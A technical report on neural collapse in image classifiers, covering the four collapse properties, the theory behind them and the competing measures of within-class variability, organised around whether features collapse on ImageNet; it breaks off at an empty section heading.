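# Neural Collapse and Whether Within-Class Feature Variability Vanishes on ImageNet

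## What neural collapse says about a trained classifier

Neural collapse is a geometric pattern that appears in image classifiers late in training. An image classifier is a neural network that gives a picture one label from a fixed list, such as "cat" or "truck". Just before choosing the label, it turns the picture into a long vector of numbers. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of neural collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, kept training networks long after they had stopped making mistakes on their training pictures. The vectors of each class drew together towards a single point, and the points of the different classes spread out evenly, as far apart as possible. Later researchers have disputed how closely the vectors of each class draw together on large and difficult image collections, especially ImageNet.

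### From picture to label

Papyan and colleagues split the network into two parts. All the layers except the last form a feature map h, which turns an image x into a vector h(x) of p numbers, the image's last-layer features. The last layer is a linear classifier. For each of the C classes, it has a weight vector w_c with p entries and a number b_c, the bias, and it gives class c the score w_c · h(x) + b_c. The network predicts the class with the highest score. A linear classifier can only divide feature space along flat boundaries, so the feature map has to arrange the classes so that flat boundaries can separate them.

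Training usually measures how wrong the scores are with the cross-entropy loss. An operation called softmax first turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. The loss on an image is then minus the natural logarithm of the probability of the correct class. *Softmax Regression*, a chapter of the online textbook Dive into Deep Learning, works through a picture with scores of 1.0 for cat, 2.2 for chicken and 0.3 for dog. The exponentials are 2.72, 9.03 and 1.35, which give probabilities of 0.21, 0.69 and 0.10. The loss is 0.37 if the picture shows a chicken and 2.30 if it shows a dog. Stochastic gradient descent, the standard training procedure, calculates how the loss on a small batch of images changes with each weight, moves all the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this many thousands of times.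 An epoch is one full pass through the training images.

Training error is a cruder measure than the loss. It is the share of training images that the network labels incorrectly, and test error is the same share on images not used in training. The chicken picture adds nothing to the training error, because its top score is the right one, yet its loss is still 0.37. The loss on an image never quite reaches zero, so gradient descent can keep lowering it even after the network labels every training image correctly. A simple way to do this is to multiply every w_c and b_c by the same number above 1, which lowers the loss on each correctly classified image without changing any decision, and nothing in the loss itself limits how large these parameters can grow.

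Weight decay, a penalty proportional to the squared size of the weights, does stop it. Under plain gradient descent, the penalty multiplies each weight by a factor slightly below 1 at every update, as Dive into Deep Learning's *Weight Decay* explains. Data augmentation, also standard, trains the network on randomly altered copies of each picture (flipped, cropped, slightly rotated) that keep the original label.

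Practitioners use weight decay and data augmentation mainly to reduce test error. Krizhevsky's *The CIFAR-10 dataset* reports that an early network had 18% test error without augmentation and 11% with it on the CIFAR-10 images described below. The textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) gives a toy example with only 12 training images. Training accuracy is 100% in every case, but accuracy on unseen images is 72.7% with neither technique, 84.0% with weight decay and 95.3% with augmentation. Networks with perfect training accuracy can therefore differ a good deal in what they have learned.

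### Four image collections

Most of the evidence on neural collapse comes from a handful of public datasets that differ greatly in difficulty. MNIST, which the textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) describes, consists of handwritten digits, and people can read nearly all of them. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 contain tiny colour photographs. CIFAR-10 has ten broad categories, such as frogs and ships, while CIFAR-100 has a hundred narrower ones, including five kinds of tree. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014) documents ImageNet-1k, the version of ImageNet that researchers used for an annual competition.

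| Dataset | Classes | Training images | Training images per class | Held-out images | Content |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 10 | 60,000 | about 6,000 | 10,000 | 28×28 greyscale digits |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 50,000 | 5,000 | 10,000 | 32×32 colour photographs |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 50,000 | 500 | 10,000 | 32×32 colour photographs |
| ImageNet-1k | 1,000 | 1,281,167 | 732 to 1,300 | 50,000 validation, 100,000 test | photographs from the web |

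The ImageNet photographs came from Flickr and other search engines, and paid online workers checked them. The organisers checked 1,500 test images by hand and found five wrong labels. The dataset is hard partly because of its size, but also because 120 of its 1,000 classes are dog breeds, so a network has to tell a whippet from similar breeds. Photographs within a class also differ in pose, lighting and background clutter, so they vary far more than images of handwritten sevens do.

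### Means and covariances

Take the last-layer features of all the training images. The average over the images of class c is the class mean, μ_c. The average over all classes is the overall mean, μ_G, and a class mean is "centred" once μ_G has been subtracted from it. Three matrices, each p by p, then describe how the features scatter:

- within-class covariance: Σ_W = average over all images of (h − μ_c)(h − μ_c)ᵀ, where c is the image's own class
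- between-class covariance: Σ_B = average over classes of (μ_c − μ_G)(μ_c − μ_G)ᵀ
- total covariance: Σ_T = average over all images of (h − μ_G)(h − μ_G)ᵀ

The trace of Σ_W, the sum of its diagonal entries, is the average squared distance from an image's features to the mean features of its class. If Σ_W is zero, all images in a class have identical features.

When all classes have equally many images, the total covariance is the sum of the within-class and between-class covariances, Σ_T = Σ_W + Σ_B. An image's deviation from the overall mean is h − μ_G = (h − μ_c) + (μ_c − μ_G). Averaging the outer product of this deviation with itself gives the two covariances plus cross terms, which are zero because deviations from a class mean average to zero within the class. For example, if a single feature has values 1 and 3 in one class and 7 and 9 in another, the class means are 2 and 8 and the overall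 mean is 5. The within-class variance is 1 and the between-class variance is 9. The squared deviations from 5 are 16, 4, 4 and 16, which average to 10, the sum of the two variances.

### The terminal phase and the four properties

Papyan and colleagues use "terminal phase" to mean the part of training after the training error reaches zero. In practice they date it from the epoch at which training accuracy reaches 99.9%, or 99.6% on ImageNet, because mislabelled images can keep a network from ever fitting every example. During this phase, the error stays effectively at zero while the loss keeps falling. Neural collapse describes what happens to the last layer during this phase. It has four parts, in which the arrows mean "approaches as training goes on".

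- NC1, vanishing within-class variability: Σ_W → 0.
- NC2, simplex class means: ‖μ_c − μ_G‖ − ‖μ_c′ − μ_G‖ → 0 for every pair of classes, and the cosine of the angle between μ_c − μ_G and μ_c′ − μ_G → −1/(C − 1) for every pair of different classes.
- NC3, classifier weights aligned with class means: W ᵀ/‖W‖ − M/‖M‖ → 0. Here W has the weight vectors w_c as its rows, M has the centred class means as its columns, and ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of squared entries.
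- NC4, nearest-class-mean decisions: the class with the highest score w_c · h + b_c → the class whose mean lies closest to h.

Under NC3, the classifier's weights and the features' class means point the same way by the end of training and differ only by a common scale. This is surprising because nothing in the network's design forces them to align.

NC4 follows from the properties before it by a short piece of algebra. Suppose each w_c equals α(μ_c − μ_G) for some positive α, and the biases take the values that suit such weights. Up to a constant, the score of class c is then α(μ_c − μ_G) · (h − μ_G). The squared distance from h to the class mean expands to

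‖h − μ_c‖² = ‖h − μ_G‖² − 2(μ_c − μ_G) · (h − μ_G) + ‖μ_c − μ_G‖².

The first term on the right is the same for all classes, and by NC2 so is the last. Only the middle term differs between classes, and it is smallest for the class with the highest score, so the trained network picks the class whose mean is nearest.

NC2 concerns only the class means, so a network could satisfy it perfectly even if the features of each class's images were scattered far from their mean. Evidence for NC2 is therefore not evidence for NC1. In the review *Neural Collapse*, Kothapalli (2022) counts a network as collapsed only when the measures of all four properties approach zero.

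### The simplex frame, for three classes and for a thousand

The arrangement in NC2 is called a simplex equiangular tight frame, or simplex frame for short. It consists of C vectors of equal length, with every pair separated by the same angle, which is as wide as possible. Papyan and colleagues define the standard version as the columns of the matrix √(C/(C − 1)) · (I − (1/C)11ᵀ), where I is the identity matrix and 1 is a column of ones. Rotating or rescaling the whole set gives another simplex frame.

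With three classes, the factor in front is √(3/2), and the columns are √(3/2) times (2/3, −1/3, −1/3), (−1/3, 2/3, −1/3) and (−1/3, −1/3, 2/3). The squared length of the first is 3/2 × (4/9 + 1/9 + 1/9) = 1. Its inner product with the second is 3/2 × (−2/9 − 2/9 + 1/9) = −1/2. Since both have length 1, the cosine between them is −1/2 and the angle is 120 degrees. The three vectors add up to zero, so they lie in a plane although each has three coordinates. In that plane they can be drawn as (1, 0), (−1/2, √3/2) and (−1/2, −√3/2), which are evenly spaced around the unit circle.

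Liu, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Generalizing and Decoupling Neural Collapse via Hyperspherical Uniformity Gap*, reproduced this picture in a real network trained on the MNIST digits 0, 1 and 2. They gave the network only two last-layer features so they could plot the feature vectors directly, and the three classes settled near three equally spaced directions.

The general cosine follows from the vectors summing to zero. If C vectors of length 1 have the same cosine a between every pair, the squared length of their sum is C + C(C − 1)a, where the first term comes from pairing each vector with itself and the second from pairing it with the others. If the sum is zero, a must be −1/(C − 1). A squared length cannot be negative, so the shared cosine cannot be any lower, which is why the arrangement counts as maximally spread. For ten classes the cosine is −1/9 and the angle is about 96 degrees.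 For 1,000 classes the cosine is −1/999 and the angle is about 90.06 degrees.

Under NC2, all the centred class means on ImageNet are very nearly at right angles to one another. Fully collapsed features therefore don't show which classes resemble each other. The means of two similar dog breeds, for example, would be no closer together than the mean of either breed and that of a lorry.

The C vectors in such a frame add up to zero, so at most C − 1 of them can be linearly independent. Exactly C − 1 are, because the matrix of their inner products (1 on the diagonal, −1/(C − 1) elsewhere) has only one zero eigenvalue, which belongs to the all-ones vector. The frame therefore spans C − 1 dimensions. Three classes need a plane, and 1,000 classes need at least 999 feature dimensions. *Generalized Neural Collapse for a Large Number of Classes* (2023) obtains the simplex frame as the optimum whenever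 the number of classes is at most the feature dimension plus one, though some papers require C dimensions instead of C − 1.

ImageNet networks usually have more feature dimensions than a simplex frame needs. *A Geometric Analysis of Neural Collapse with Unconstrained Features* (2021) gives 2,048 as the typical feature dimension of a ResNet, a widely used family of networks, trained on ImageNet. A shortage of dimensions would therefore not explain a failure of collapse on ImageNet. Liu and colleagues mention face recognition systems with more than 85,000 classes and about 512 features, where no simplex frame can exist and the most one can hope for is some other even spread.

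### Does the first property hold on ImageNet?

Papers number the properties of neural collapse differently. *Towards Demystifying the Generalization Behaviors When Neural Collapse Emerges* (2023) uses NC2 for the alignment of the classifier with the class means and NC3 for the simplex frame. *Reducing Class-Wise Performance Disparity via Margin Regularization* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses NC1 for the simplex arrangement of the classifier weights and NC2 for variability collapse, so its statement that NC2 fails on ImageNet refers to NC1 in the 2020 order. This report uses the 2020 order from here on.

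Zhu and colleagues write that variability collapse "does not materialize" on large and hard datasets such as ImageNet, where they find that the spread within classes stays substantial and differs from class to class. Papyan and colleagues had reported variability collapse on all seven of their datasets, including ImageNet. Both groups measured trained networks, so at least part of the disagreement must come from what they measured and how they trained the networks.

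If the features of each class shrink to a single point, the class mean describes them completely, and the network's last layer reduces to a list of evenly spaced points. If they stay spread out, two classes could have means of equal length at the standard angle and still differ in how widely their features scatter, and so perhaps in how often the network misclassifies them. The simplex description doesn't capture that difference. It therefore matters whether within-class variability vanishes on large, hard datasets and, if it doesn't, how much of the theory still holds without that assumption.

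## Why theory predicts that features collapse

The usual explanation for collapse is that mapping all the images of a class to one point gives the lowest possible training loss for features and weights of a given size. Nothing in the network's design forces this arrangement. Proving that it minimizes the loss is hard for a real network, because every feature vector depends on the weights of all the earlier layers. Mixon and colleagues (2020), in *Neural collapse with unconstrained features*, therefore proposed a simplified model that leaves out those layers, and most of the theory of neural collapse builds on it.

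### The unconstrained features model

The model treats the feature vector of each training image as a list of free numbers, which training can adjust directly, just as it adjusts weights. Hong and Ling (2023), in *Neural Collapse for Unconstrained Feature Model under Cross-entropy Loss with Imbalanced Data*, write it as a minimisation problem. There are N training images in C classes, and h_{c,i} stands for the features of image i in class c. The task is to choose all the features, weights and biases so as to minimise

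(1/N) Σ_{c,i} loss(W h_{c,i} + b, c) + (λ_W/2)‖W‖² + (λ_H/2)‖H‖² + (λ_b/2)‖b‖².

Here the loss is cross-entropy, ‖H‖² is the sum of the squared lengths of all N feature vectors, and the λs are positive constants that set the strength of each penalty. The penalty on W is ordinary weight decay, and the penalty on H is a rough substitute for weight decay on the missing layers. The formula uses the images' labels but not their pixels.

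Hong and Ling justify treating features as free variables with the universal approximation theorem, which states that a large enough neural network can approximate a very wide range of functions. Such a network could map any finite set of distinct images to whatever points minimize the loss.

### Why each class shrinks to a point

The proof of NC1 takes a few lines. If we fix the classifier and replace every feature vector of class c with the class mean μ_c, two parts of the objective change.

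- The loss cannot rise. Cross-entropy is a convex function of the scores, and the scores depend linearly on the features, so the loss at the average of several feature vectors is at most the average of their losses.
- The feature penalty falls. The average of ‖h‖² over a class equals ‖μ_c‖² plus the average of ‖h − μ_c‖², and the replacement removes the second term.

Any arrangement with some spread inside a class therefore has a cheaper alternative, and the minimum has no spread at all.

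As a numerical example, two images of one class in a two-class problem might each have a single feature equal to the correct class's score minus the other class's score. If the features are 1 and 3, the losses are 0.313 and 0.049, which average 0.181. Moving both features to their mean, 2, lowers the average loss to 0.127 and the average squared feature from 5 to 4.

This proof requires the feature penalty. The loss depends on the features only through the scores, and a classifier for 1,000 classes computes only 1,000 scores. If the features have 2,048 dimensions, as in a typical ImageNet ResNet, they can vary in at least 1,048 independent directions without changing any score. Only the penalty reduces variation within a class in those directions, and standard training of real networks includes no such penalty.

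Mixon and colleagues studied what happens without it. Kothapalli describes simulations with three classes, nine images and squared error as the loss. Gradient descent came close to collapse when all the free numbers started near zero, but when they started further from zero, the final deviation from collapse was orders of magnitude larger.

### Why the class means form a simplex frame

Once each class is a point, only the C means and the classifier are left to place. For each class c and each wrong class j, define the gap as the score of c minus the score of j at the point μ_c:

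g_{cj} = (w_c − w_j) · μ_c + b_c − b_j.

The loss on class c is ln(1 + Σ_{j≠c} exp(−g_{cj})), which is convex and symmetric in the gaps. For a given average gap ḡ, the average loss is therefore lowest when all the gaps are equal, and its minimum is ln(1 + (C − 1)exp(−ḡ)).

The next step is to make the average gap as large as possible for a given total size of weights and features. The biases cancel in the average, so their penalty drives them to zero. What remains is

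ḡ = (1/(C − 1)) Σ_c (w_c − w̄) · μ_c,

where w̄ is the average weight vector. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this sum is largest when w̄ is zero and every w_c is the same positive multiple α of μ_c, which gives NC3. The equal gaps then require α(‖μ_c‖² − μ_j · μ_c) to be the same number for every pair. Exchanging c and j shows that all the means have the same length, and so every pair also has the same inner product. The means add up to zero because the weight vectors do. Equal lengths, equal angles and a zero sum define the simplex frame.

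Hong and Ling also calculate the gaps between the scores. When classes are equal in size, every gap at the minimum equals ln(√C/(λ√N) − C + 1), where λ = √(λ_W λ_H). Their experiments set λ_W to 0.001 and λ_H to 0.000001. For the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, this gives a gap of about 6.1, so the model assigns each image's correct class a probability of 0.98. If λ reaches 1/√(NC), about 0.0014 for CIFAR-10, the penalties outweigh the loss and every feature vector is zero at the minimum. This also eliminates within-class variability, but the features no longer distinguish the classes.

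### The argument from vanishing noise

Papyan and colleagues reached the simplex frame by another route in their 2020 paper. They imagined a designer who can choose the class means, each of length at most 1, and a linear classifier to go with them. An image's features are its class mean plus random Gaussian noise, which has the same standard deviation σ in every direction and for every class. As σ shrinks, the probability of a wrong decision falls roughly like exp(−β/σ²). The number β is the error exponent, and a larger β means that errors vanish faster. Papyan and colleagues proved that the best possible exponent is

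β* = C/(C − 1) × 1/4,

and that only simplex frames achieve it.

The value of β* follows from the distances between class means. Noise causes an error when it moves a feature vector past the midpoint between two means. If the means are a distance d apart, the probability of an error shrinks like exp(−d²/(8σ²)), so the closest pair of means determines β. For C vectors of length at most 1, the squared distance averaged over all pairs is at most 2C/(C − 1). The smallest squared distance cannot exceed the average, and equals it only if all the distances are equal. Dividing 2C/(C − 1) by 8 gives β*.

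The best exponent is 0.375 for three classes, 0.278 for ten, and 0.25025 for ImageNet's 1,000. Class means of length 1 at right angles to one another achieve 0.25, so the simplex frame's exponent on ImageNet is only a tenth of a percent larger.

The theorem is not evidence for NC1, because it assumes that the noise around the means is already close to zero. Papyan and colleagues acknowledge this and derive the other three properties from variability collapse. The theorem also assumes equal noise in all classes. If some classes scattered more widely than others, equal distances between the means might no longer be the best design.

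### Testing the premises

The unconstrained features model provides the stronger argument for collapse because it implies NC1 as well as the other neural collapse properties. It depends on five premises, but the proof of NC1 does not use all of them.

| Premise | Used for NC1 | Used for the simplex frame |
|---|---|---|
| Features can go anywhere | yes | yes |
| Identical images have identical labels | yes | yes |
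| Classes are equally large | no | yes |
| There are at least C − 1 feature dimensions | no | yes |
| Training reaches the minimum | yes | yes |

**Features can go anywhere.** Suppose the training set holds two almost identical photographs of a slender dog, one labelled "whippet" and the other "Italian greyhound". In the model this makes no difference. Each photograph has its own free vector, and the two vectors go to the means of different classes. A real network has to apply the same function to both. If that function stretches distances by at most a factor s, then

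‖h(x) − h(x′)‖ ≤ s‖x − x′‖.

With 1,000 classes and centred means of length 1, the two class means are about 1.41 apart. If the two photographs are 0.01 apart, the stretching factor s must be at least 141, and if they are 0.001 apart, it must be at least 1,410. A smooth network cannot stretch distances that much, and weight decay pushes training towards smooth networks because large stretching factors need large weights. The solution with the lowest loss, including the weight decay penalty, may therefore leave both feature vectors somewhere between the two means, so neither class would collapse. To a lesser degree, the same applies to any photograph that looks more like another class than its own.

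The model does well on CIFAR-10, an easier dataset. Hong and Ling trained networks on subsets of it with unequal class sizes and compared each class's average scores with the model's solution. The relative error settled at about 4% in one case and about 10% in another where the class sizes differed more. However, this test favours the model, because they added an explicit penalty on the last-layer features to make training match it.

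**Identical images have identical labels.** A picture that appears under two labels has only one feature vector, which cannot equal both class means. Súkeník, Lampert and Mondelli (2025), in *Neural Collapse is Globally Optimal in Deep Regularized ResNets and Transformers*, rule this out by assuming that all training images differ. They note that the premise fails in next-word prediction, since the same opening words can continue in many ways, and that one shouldn't expect collapse there.

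The premise still holds if a single photograph is mislabelled. In the model, the photograph's free vector goes to the mean of the wrong class. In a real network, the mislabelled photograph causes the same problem as the two dogs, because it still resembles the images of its true class. If the training set had the error rate that the ImageNet organisers found in their test images, it would contain about 4,300 such photographs.

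**The theory assumes that classes are equally large and that there are enough dimensions.** Hong and Ling prove that when class sizes are unequal, NC1 still holds in the model, but the class means no longer form a simplex frame. The angles between the means then depend on the class sizes, and under strong enough penalties the means of the small classes merge. They tested this with a ResNet on CIFAR-10, using 500 images for each of three classes and 100 for each of the other seven. The theory predicts that the means of the seven small classes merge at λ ≈ 0.0045, which the experiment confirmed. It also predicts that all ten means merge at λ ≈ 0.0102, but in the experiment they merged at a lower λ, between 0.0086 and 0.0094.

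The full ImageNet training set is mildly unbalanced, but Papyan and colleagues balanced it by using 600 images from every class. Networks trained on ImageNet also have more feature dimensions than the theory requires. The proof of NC1 doesn't rely on balanced classes or on having enough dimensions, so a violation of either premise can't explain a failure of NC1.

**Training reaches the minimum.** Gradient descent can stall wherever the slope of the objective is zero. *A Geometric Analysis of Neural Collapse with Unconstrained Features* proves that, in the model with penalties, the only such points are the collapsed solutions and strict saddles, from which some direction always curves downhill, so training cannot get trapped in a worse local minimum. Kothapalli explains that the proof needs more feature dimensions than classes because the downhill direction uses dimensions that the classifier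 ignores, and that the random noise in stochastic gradient descent helps training find this direction. The result does not limit how long training takes to reach the minimum, and it does not extend to deep networks, whose landscape Hong and Ling call "inherently different".

Training time matters most when there are no penalties, because the loss then has no minimum to reach. *Diagonalizing the Softmax* (Garrod, Keating and Thrampoulidis, 2025) proves that gradient descent with infinitely small steps still approaches the simplex frame in the model when the number of classes is a power of two and training begins from a special family of starting points. These starting points already give all images of a class the same features, so the proof covers only NC2 and NC3.

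Collapse can be slow because the gradient on the scores is proportional to the probability that the model still gives to wrong classes. With ten classes, this probability is 0.022 when the correct class's score is 6 above every other score, and 0.00006 when it is 12 above, about 400 times less. From an unlucky start, training can also stay near an uncollapsed saddle point for an arbitrarily long time, although Garrod and colleagues found that the usual small random starting values keep it away from these points.

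### Proofs about whole networks

Two recent results do without free features and deal with networks that compute their features from images.

*Wide Neural Networks Trained with Weight Decay Provably Exhibit Neural Collapse* (Jacot, Súkeník et al., 2024) proves NC1 for networks trained by ordinary gradient descent. The networks end in at least two linear layers and are trained with squared error, which compares the scores with a target of 1 for the right class and 0 for the others. The proof divides training into two phases.

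1. The loss falls until the scores nearly match their targets. All images of a class then have nearly the same scores, so their features can differ only in directions that the last layer ignores.
2. Weight decay slowly brings the last two weight matrices into balance, so that W_LᵀW_L ≈ W_{L−1}W_{L−1}ᵀ, where W_L belongs to the last layer and W_{L−1} to the one before. The earlier of the two layers then produces almost nothing in the directions that the last layer ignores, and the leftover variation disappears.

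The balance between the layers thus has the same effect as the artificial feature penalty in the simplified model. The second phase takes time proportional to 1/λ, where λ is now the strength of weight decay. In experiments, Rangamani and Unal (2026), in *Deep Neural Regression Collapse*, likewise found that weight decay was necessary for a similar kind of collapse in networks that predict numbers instead of classes.

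Jacot and colleagues thus no longer assume that features can take any value or that training reaches the minimum. Their proof instead requires smooth activation functions, suitable starting weights, and a first layer with at least as many units as there are training images, which for ImageNet means more than 1.28 million. They expect the result to hold for narrower networks too, but haven't proved it. A standard ResNet has one linear layer at the end, not two, and is normally trained with cross-entropy. Jacot and colleagues ran their experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10.

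Súkeník and colleagues study ResNets and transformers (the architecture behind language models, also used for images), which are closer to current practice, with weight decay and either cross-entropy or squared error. Both kinds of network are made of blocks that each add a correction to the vector they receive. The paper proves that the best possible weights give nearly collapsed features, and that the distance from full collapse shrinks roughly like 1/√L as the number of blocks L grows.

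This is because a deep network of this kind can move features with almost no weight decay penalty. Suppose each block multiplies a number by 1 + x, and the whole network has to multiply it by e², about 7.39. A single block needs x = 6.39, which gives a squared weight of 40.8. With ten blocks, each needs x = 0.221, and the squared weights add up to 0.49. With a hundred blocks, the sum is 0.041. As the number of blocks grows without bound, the penalty on the earlier layers goes to zero, leaving an unconstrained features model. The network can then send even the two dogs to different class means, provided their photographs aren't identical.

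The proof constructs a network in which a separate group of blocks moves each training image, so ImageNet would need over a million blocks. The deepest ResNet that Papyan and colleagues trained on it has 152 layers. The bound on the weight penalty in this construction also grows with the inverse square of a margin that shrinks as two training images get closer. To keep the bound the same for images ten times closer together, the network has to be a hundred times deeper. Another construction might need far less depth, since this is only an upper bound for one construction. The proof also assumes the best weights and doesn't establish that training finds them, although collapse did become more complete with depth in experiments with up to 34 blocks on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and film reviews.

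A more serious limitation is that the calculation above assumes one weight per block, while blocks in standard ResNets contain two or three layers of weights. With two layers, each block multiplies its input by 1 + x², and the sum of the squared weights no longer vanishes with depth. Súkeník and colleagues can then prove collapse only if weight decay on all layers but the last gets weaker as the network gets deeper.

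Súkeník and colleagues argue that with constant weight decay, the best weights stop short of collapse. Close to the collapsed state the loss is nearly flat, so moving the features the last small distance ε reduces it only by an amount of order ε². In a two-layer block, that movement increases the weight penalty by an amount of order ε. When ε is 0.01, the penalty rises by something of order 0.01 and the loss falls by something of order 0.0001, so the step makes their sum larger. They present this as an intuitive argument, not a full proof, but an experiment supports it. In ResNets with two-layer blocks trained on MNIST with constant weight decay, the measures of collapse hardly changed with depth.

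ImageNet ResNets are usually trained with constant weight decay, and their blocks have more than one layer. It is still unclear whether these networks can place features wherever the loss would be lowest, and whether a few hundred epochs are enough to reach the minimum. The prediction of collapse depends on both. If the argument about two-layer blocks is right, some spread would remain within each class even at the minimum. Theory gives a reason to expect the features of a class to draw together on ImageNet, but there is no proof yet that the spread should vanish.

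## How within-class variability is measured and what counts as vanishing

Whether the features of a class converge on ImageNet depends partly on the measure of spread. Researchers use at least six, and the same features can look compact by one and widely scattered by another.

An invented example shows how much the measures can differ. A network has 1,000 classes and 2,048 last-layer features. The overall mean has length 10. The centred class means have length 2, form a simplex frame and are perpendicular to the overall mean. In every class, the root-mean-square deviation from the class mean is 3.

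### Why the raw scatter is not enough

The simplest measure of scatter is the trace of Σ_W, which in the example is 3² = 9. But the trace depends on the scale of the features, which has no meaning by itself. Dividing every feature by 3 and multiplying the classifier's weights by 3 reduces the trace from 9 to 1 without changing any of the scores. The trace can also rise during training while the classes become better separated, if the distances between class means grow faster than the scatter.

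Galanti, György and Hutter (2022) point out in *Generalization Bounds for Few-Shot Transfer Learning with Pretrained Classifiers* that NC1 alone concerns only unnormalised within-class variance. A claim about relative variance also requires the class means to stay a fixed distance apart, which is part of NC2. Common measures therefore normalise the within-class scatter, and they differ mainly in what they divide it by.

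### Dividing by the distance between classes

*Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (Hui, Belkin and Nakkiran, 2022) uses the plain variance ratio, tr Σ_W / tr Σ_B. It divides the average squared distance from an image's features to their class mean by the average squared length of the centred class means. In the example it is 9/4 = 2.25. *Neural Collapse Dynamics* (2026) uses the same ratio but calls it "NC1", a label that other papers give to the covariance ratio described below.

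Hui and colleagues measure the scatter at every training step around the class means from the final step. The average squared distance to a final mean equals the average squared distance to the current mean plus the squared distance between the two means. Part of the fall in their curves therefore comes from the class means moving toward their final positions. The squared distance between the two means is zero at the last step.

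Galanti, György and Hutter (2021), in *On the Role of Neural Collapse in Transfer Learning*, compare classes two at a time. Their class-distance normalised variance for classes i and j is

V(i, j) = (s_i² + s_j²) / (2‖μ_i − μ_j‖²),

where s_i is the root-mean-square deviation in class i. They then average V over all pairs of classes. Their 2022 paper puts only s_i² in the numerator and drops the 2, which gives the same average over all ordered pairs. In a simplex frame of 1,000 vectors of length 2, the squared distance between any two is 8.008, so the measure is 9/8.008, or about 1.12. For a large simplex frame it is always about half the plain variance ratio.

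If the class means do not form a simplex frame, comparing pairs of classes shows which ones lie close together, but the average over all pairs can obscure this. Pairs drawn from ImageNet's 120 dog breeds make up only 1.4% of all pairs of classes. If V were 9 for every pair of breeds, eight times its value elsewhere, the average would rise only from 1.12 to 1.24.

Both measures add up the variance over all directions, so they are poor indicators of how often the network confuses two classes. Even a variance ratio well above 1 is compatible with perfect accuracy. In the example, the typical deviation of 3 is larger than the distance between two class means, 2.83. But if the scatter is spread evenly over 999 directions, the standard deviation along any one of them is only 3/√999, about 0.095. A feature vector would have to move 1.41 from its own class mean toward another, about 15 standard deviations,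 to end up nearer to the other mean, so a nearest-class-mean rule would practically never make a mistake.

### Comparing the variances direction by direction

The covariance ratio of Papyan and colleagues takes direction into account. The eigenvectors of Σ_B are a set of perpendicular directions, and v_k is the variance of the class means along direction k. If w_k is the within-class variance along the same direction, then

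covariance ratio = tr(Σ_W Σ_B†)/C = (1/C) Σ_k w_k/v_k.

The trace includes only directions in which the class means differ, because the pseudoinverse Σ_B† is zero in all others. Statisticians use the trace, without dividing it by the number of classes, to predict misclassification. Rotating all the features or rescaling them by a common factor doesn't change the trace, so its values can be compared across epochs.

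In the example, the class means span 999 dimensions, with v_k = 4/999 in each. If all the within-class scatter lies in this span, the covariance ratio is about 2.25, like the plain variance ratio. If the scatter is spread evenly over all 2,048 dimensions, 49% of it lies in the span and the ratio is 1.10. If the scatter lies entirely outside the span, the ratio is zero, although no class has collapsed.

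In *Quantifying the Variability Collapse of Neural Networks*, Xu and Liu (2023) trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet and split the within-class scatter, Σ_W, into the part inside the span of the class means and the part outside it. The inside part fell steadily during training, while the outside part, which no feature penalty limited, kept growing. Xu and Liu conclude that Σ_W may not approach zero in practice, and that a useful measure should not require it to.

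The covariance ratio also depends heavily on directions in which the class means barely differ, because it divides by v_k. If v_k were a thousand times smaller in one of the example's 999 directions, that direction alone would add 2.25 to the ratio, doubling it. Xu and Liu found that the 999th eigenvalue of Σ_B in their ResNet-50 was about 0.002, far below the typical size of the others. Rounding errors make this worse by turning eigenvalues that should be zero into tiny positive numbers. Software discards eigenvalues below some threshold, and the right threshold varies with the network and the dataset.

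Galanti and colleagues do not divide by C in their 2021 paper. Without that division, the 2.25 in the example would be about 2,250.

Xu and Liu propose a more stable alternative, the variability collapse index:

VCI = 1 − tr(Σ_T† Σ_B)/rank(Σ_B).

They derive the index from how well a linear function of the features can predict the labels when its weights are chosen to minimise squared error. When Σ_B has its full rank of C − 1, the index is that function's squared error divided by the squared error from giving all classes the same score. An index of 0 means the function predicts every label exactly, and an index of 1 means the features don't improve its predictions at all.

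If the scatter lies along the same directions as the class means, the index is the average of w_k/(w_k + v_k) over the directions of the span. No direction can contribute more than 1/999 in the example, so a tiny v_k can raise the index only slightly. If the scatter is even inside the span, the index is 9/13, or 0.69.

The index also stays the same under any invertible linear transformation of the features, but the covariance ratio can change. Xu and Liu show this with two features, where the class means differ only in the first and the within-class variance is 1 in both. Adding the second feature to the first doubles the covariance ratio from 1 to 2, while the index stays at 0.5. A linear classifier can still separate the classes equally well, because it can subtract the second feature again.

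As a result, the index can be close to zero even when features scatter widely. If all the scatter in the example lay along a single direction of the span, the index would be about 0.001, while the covariance ratio would still be 2.25, because a linear classifier could ignore that direction. The index therefore measures how much the scatter hampers a linear classifier, not whether each class has shrunk to a point.

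### Dividing by the length of the class mean

Zhu and colleagues base their claim about ImageNet partly on the spread ratio, s_c/‖μ_c‖, averaged over classes. The ratio is computed separately for each class, which helps when comparing easy and hard classes. However, the class mean μ_c is uncentred, so its length includes the contribution of the overall mean. In the example, that length is √(10² + 2²), about 10.2, and the spread ratio is 0.29.

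Adding the same vector to every feature vector changes the spread ratio but not the distances between them, and the classifier's biases can cancel the effect on the scores. Subtracting the overall mean would make the spread ratio in the example 3/2 = 1.5. Many networks have a large overall mean because their last activation function, ReLU, replaces negative values with zero.

The spread ratio is also a ratio of lengths, whereas the variance ratios use squared lengths. Zhu and colleagues give a spread ratio of about 0.33 for ImageNet, which is 0.11 when squared. Since the centred class means are on average shorter than the uncentred ones, the plain variance ratio of the same network should be at least roughly 0.11, and could be far higher depending on the length of the overall mean.

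The table shows the example under three assumptions about where the scatter lies.

| Measure | Evenly inside the span of the class means | Evenly over all 2,048 dimensions | Entirely outside the span |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trace of Σ_W | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Plain variance ratio | 2.25 | 2.25 | 2.25 |
| Class-distance normalised variance | 1.12 | 1.12 | 1.12 |
| Covariance ratio | 2.25 | 1.10 | 0 |
| Variability collapse index | 0.69 | 0.52 | 0 |
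| Spread ratio | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.29 |

### When the measures disagree about a trend

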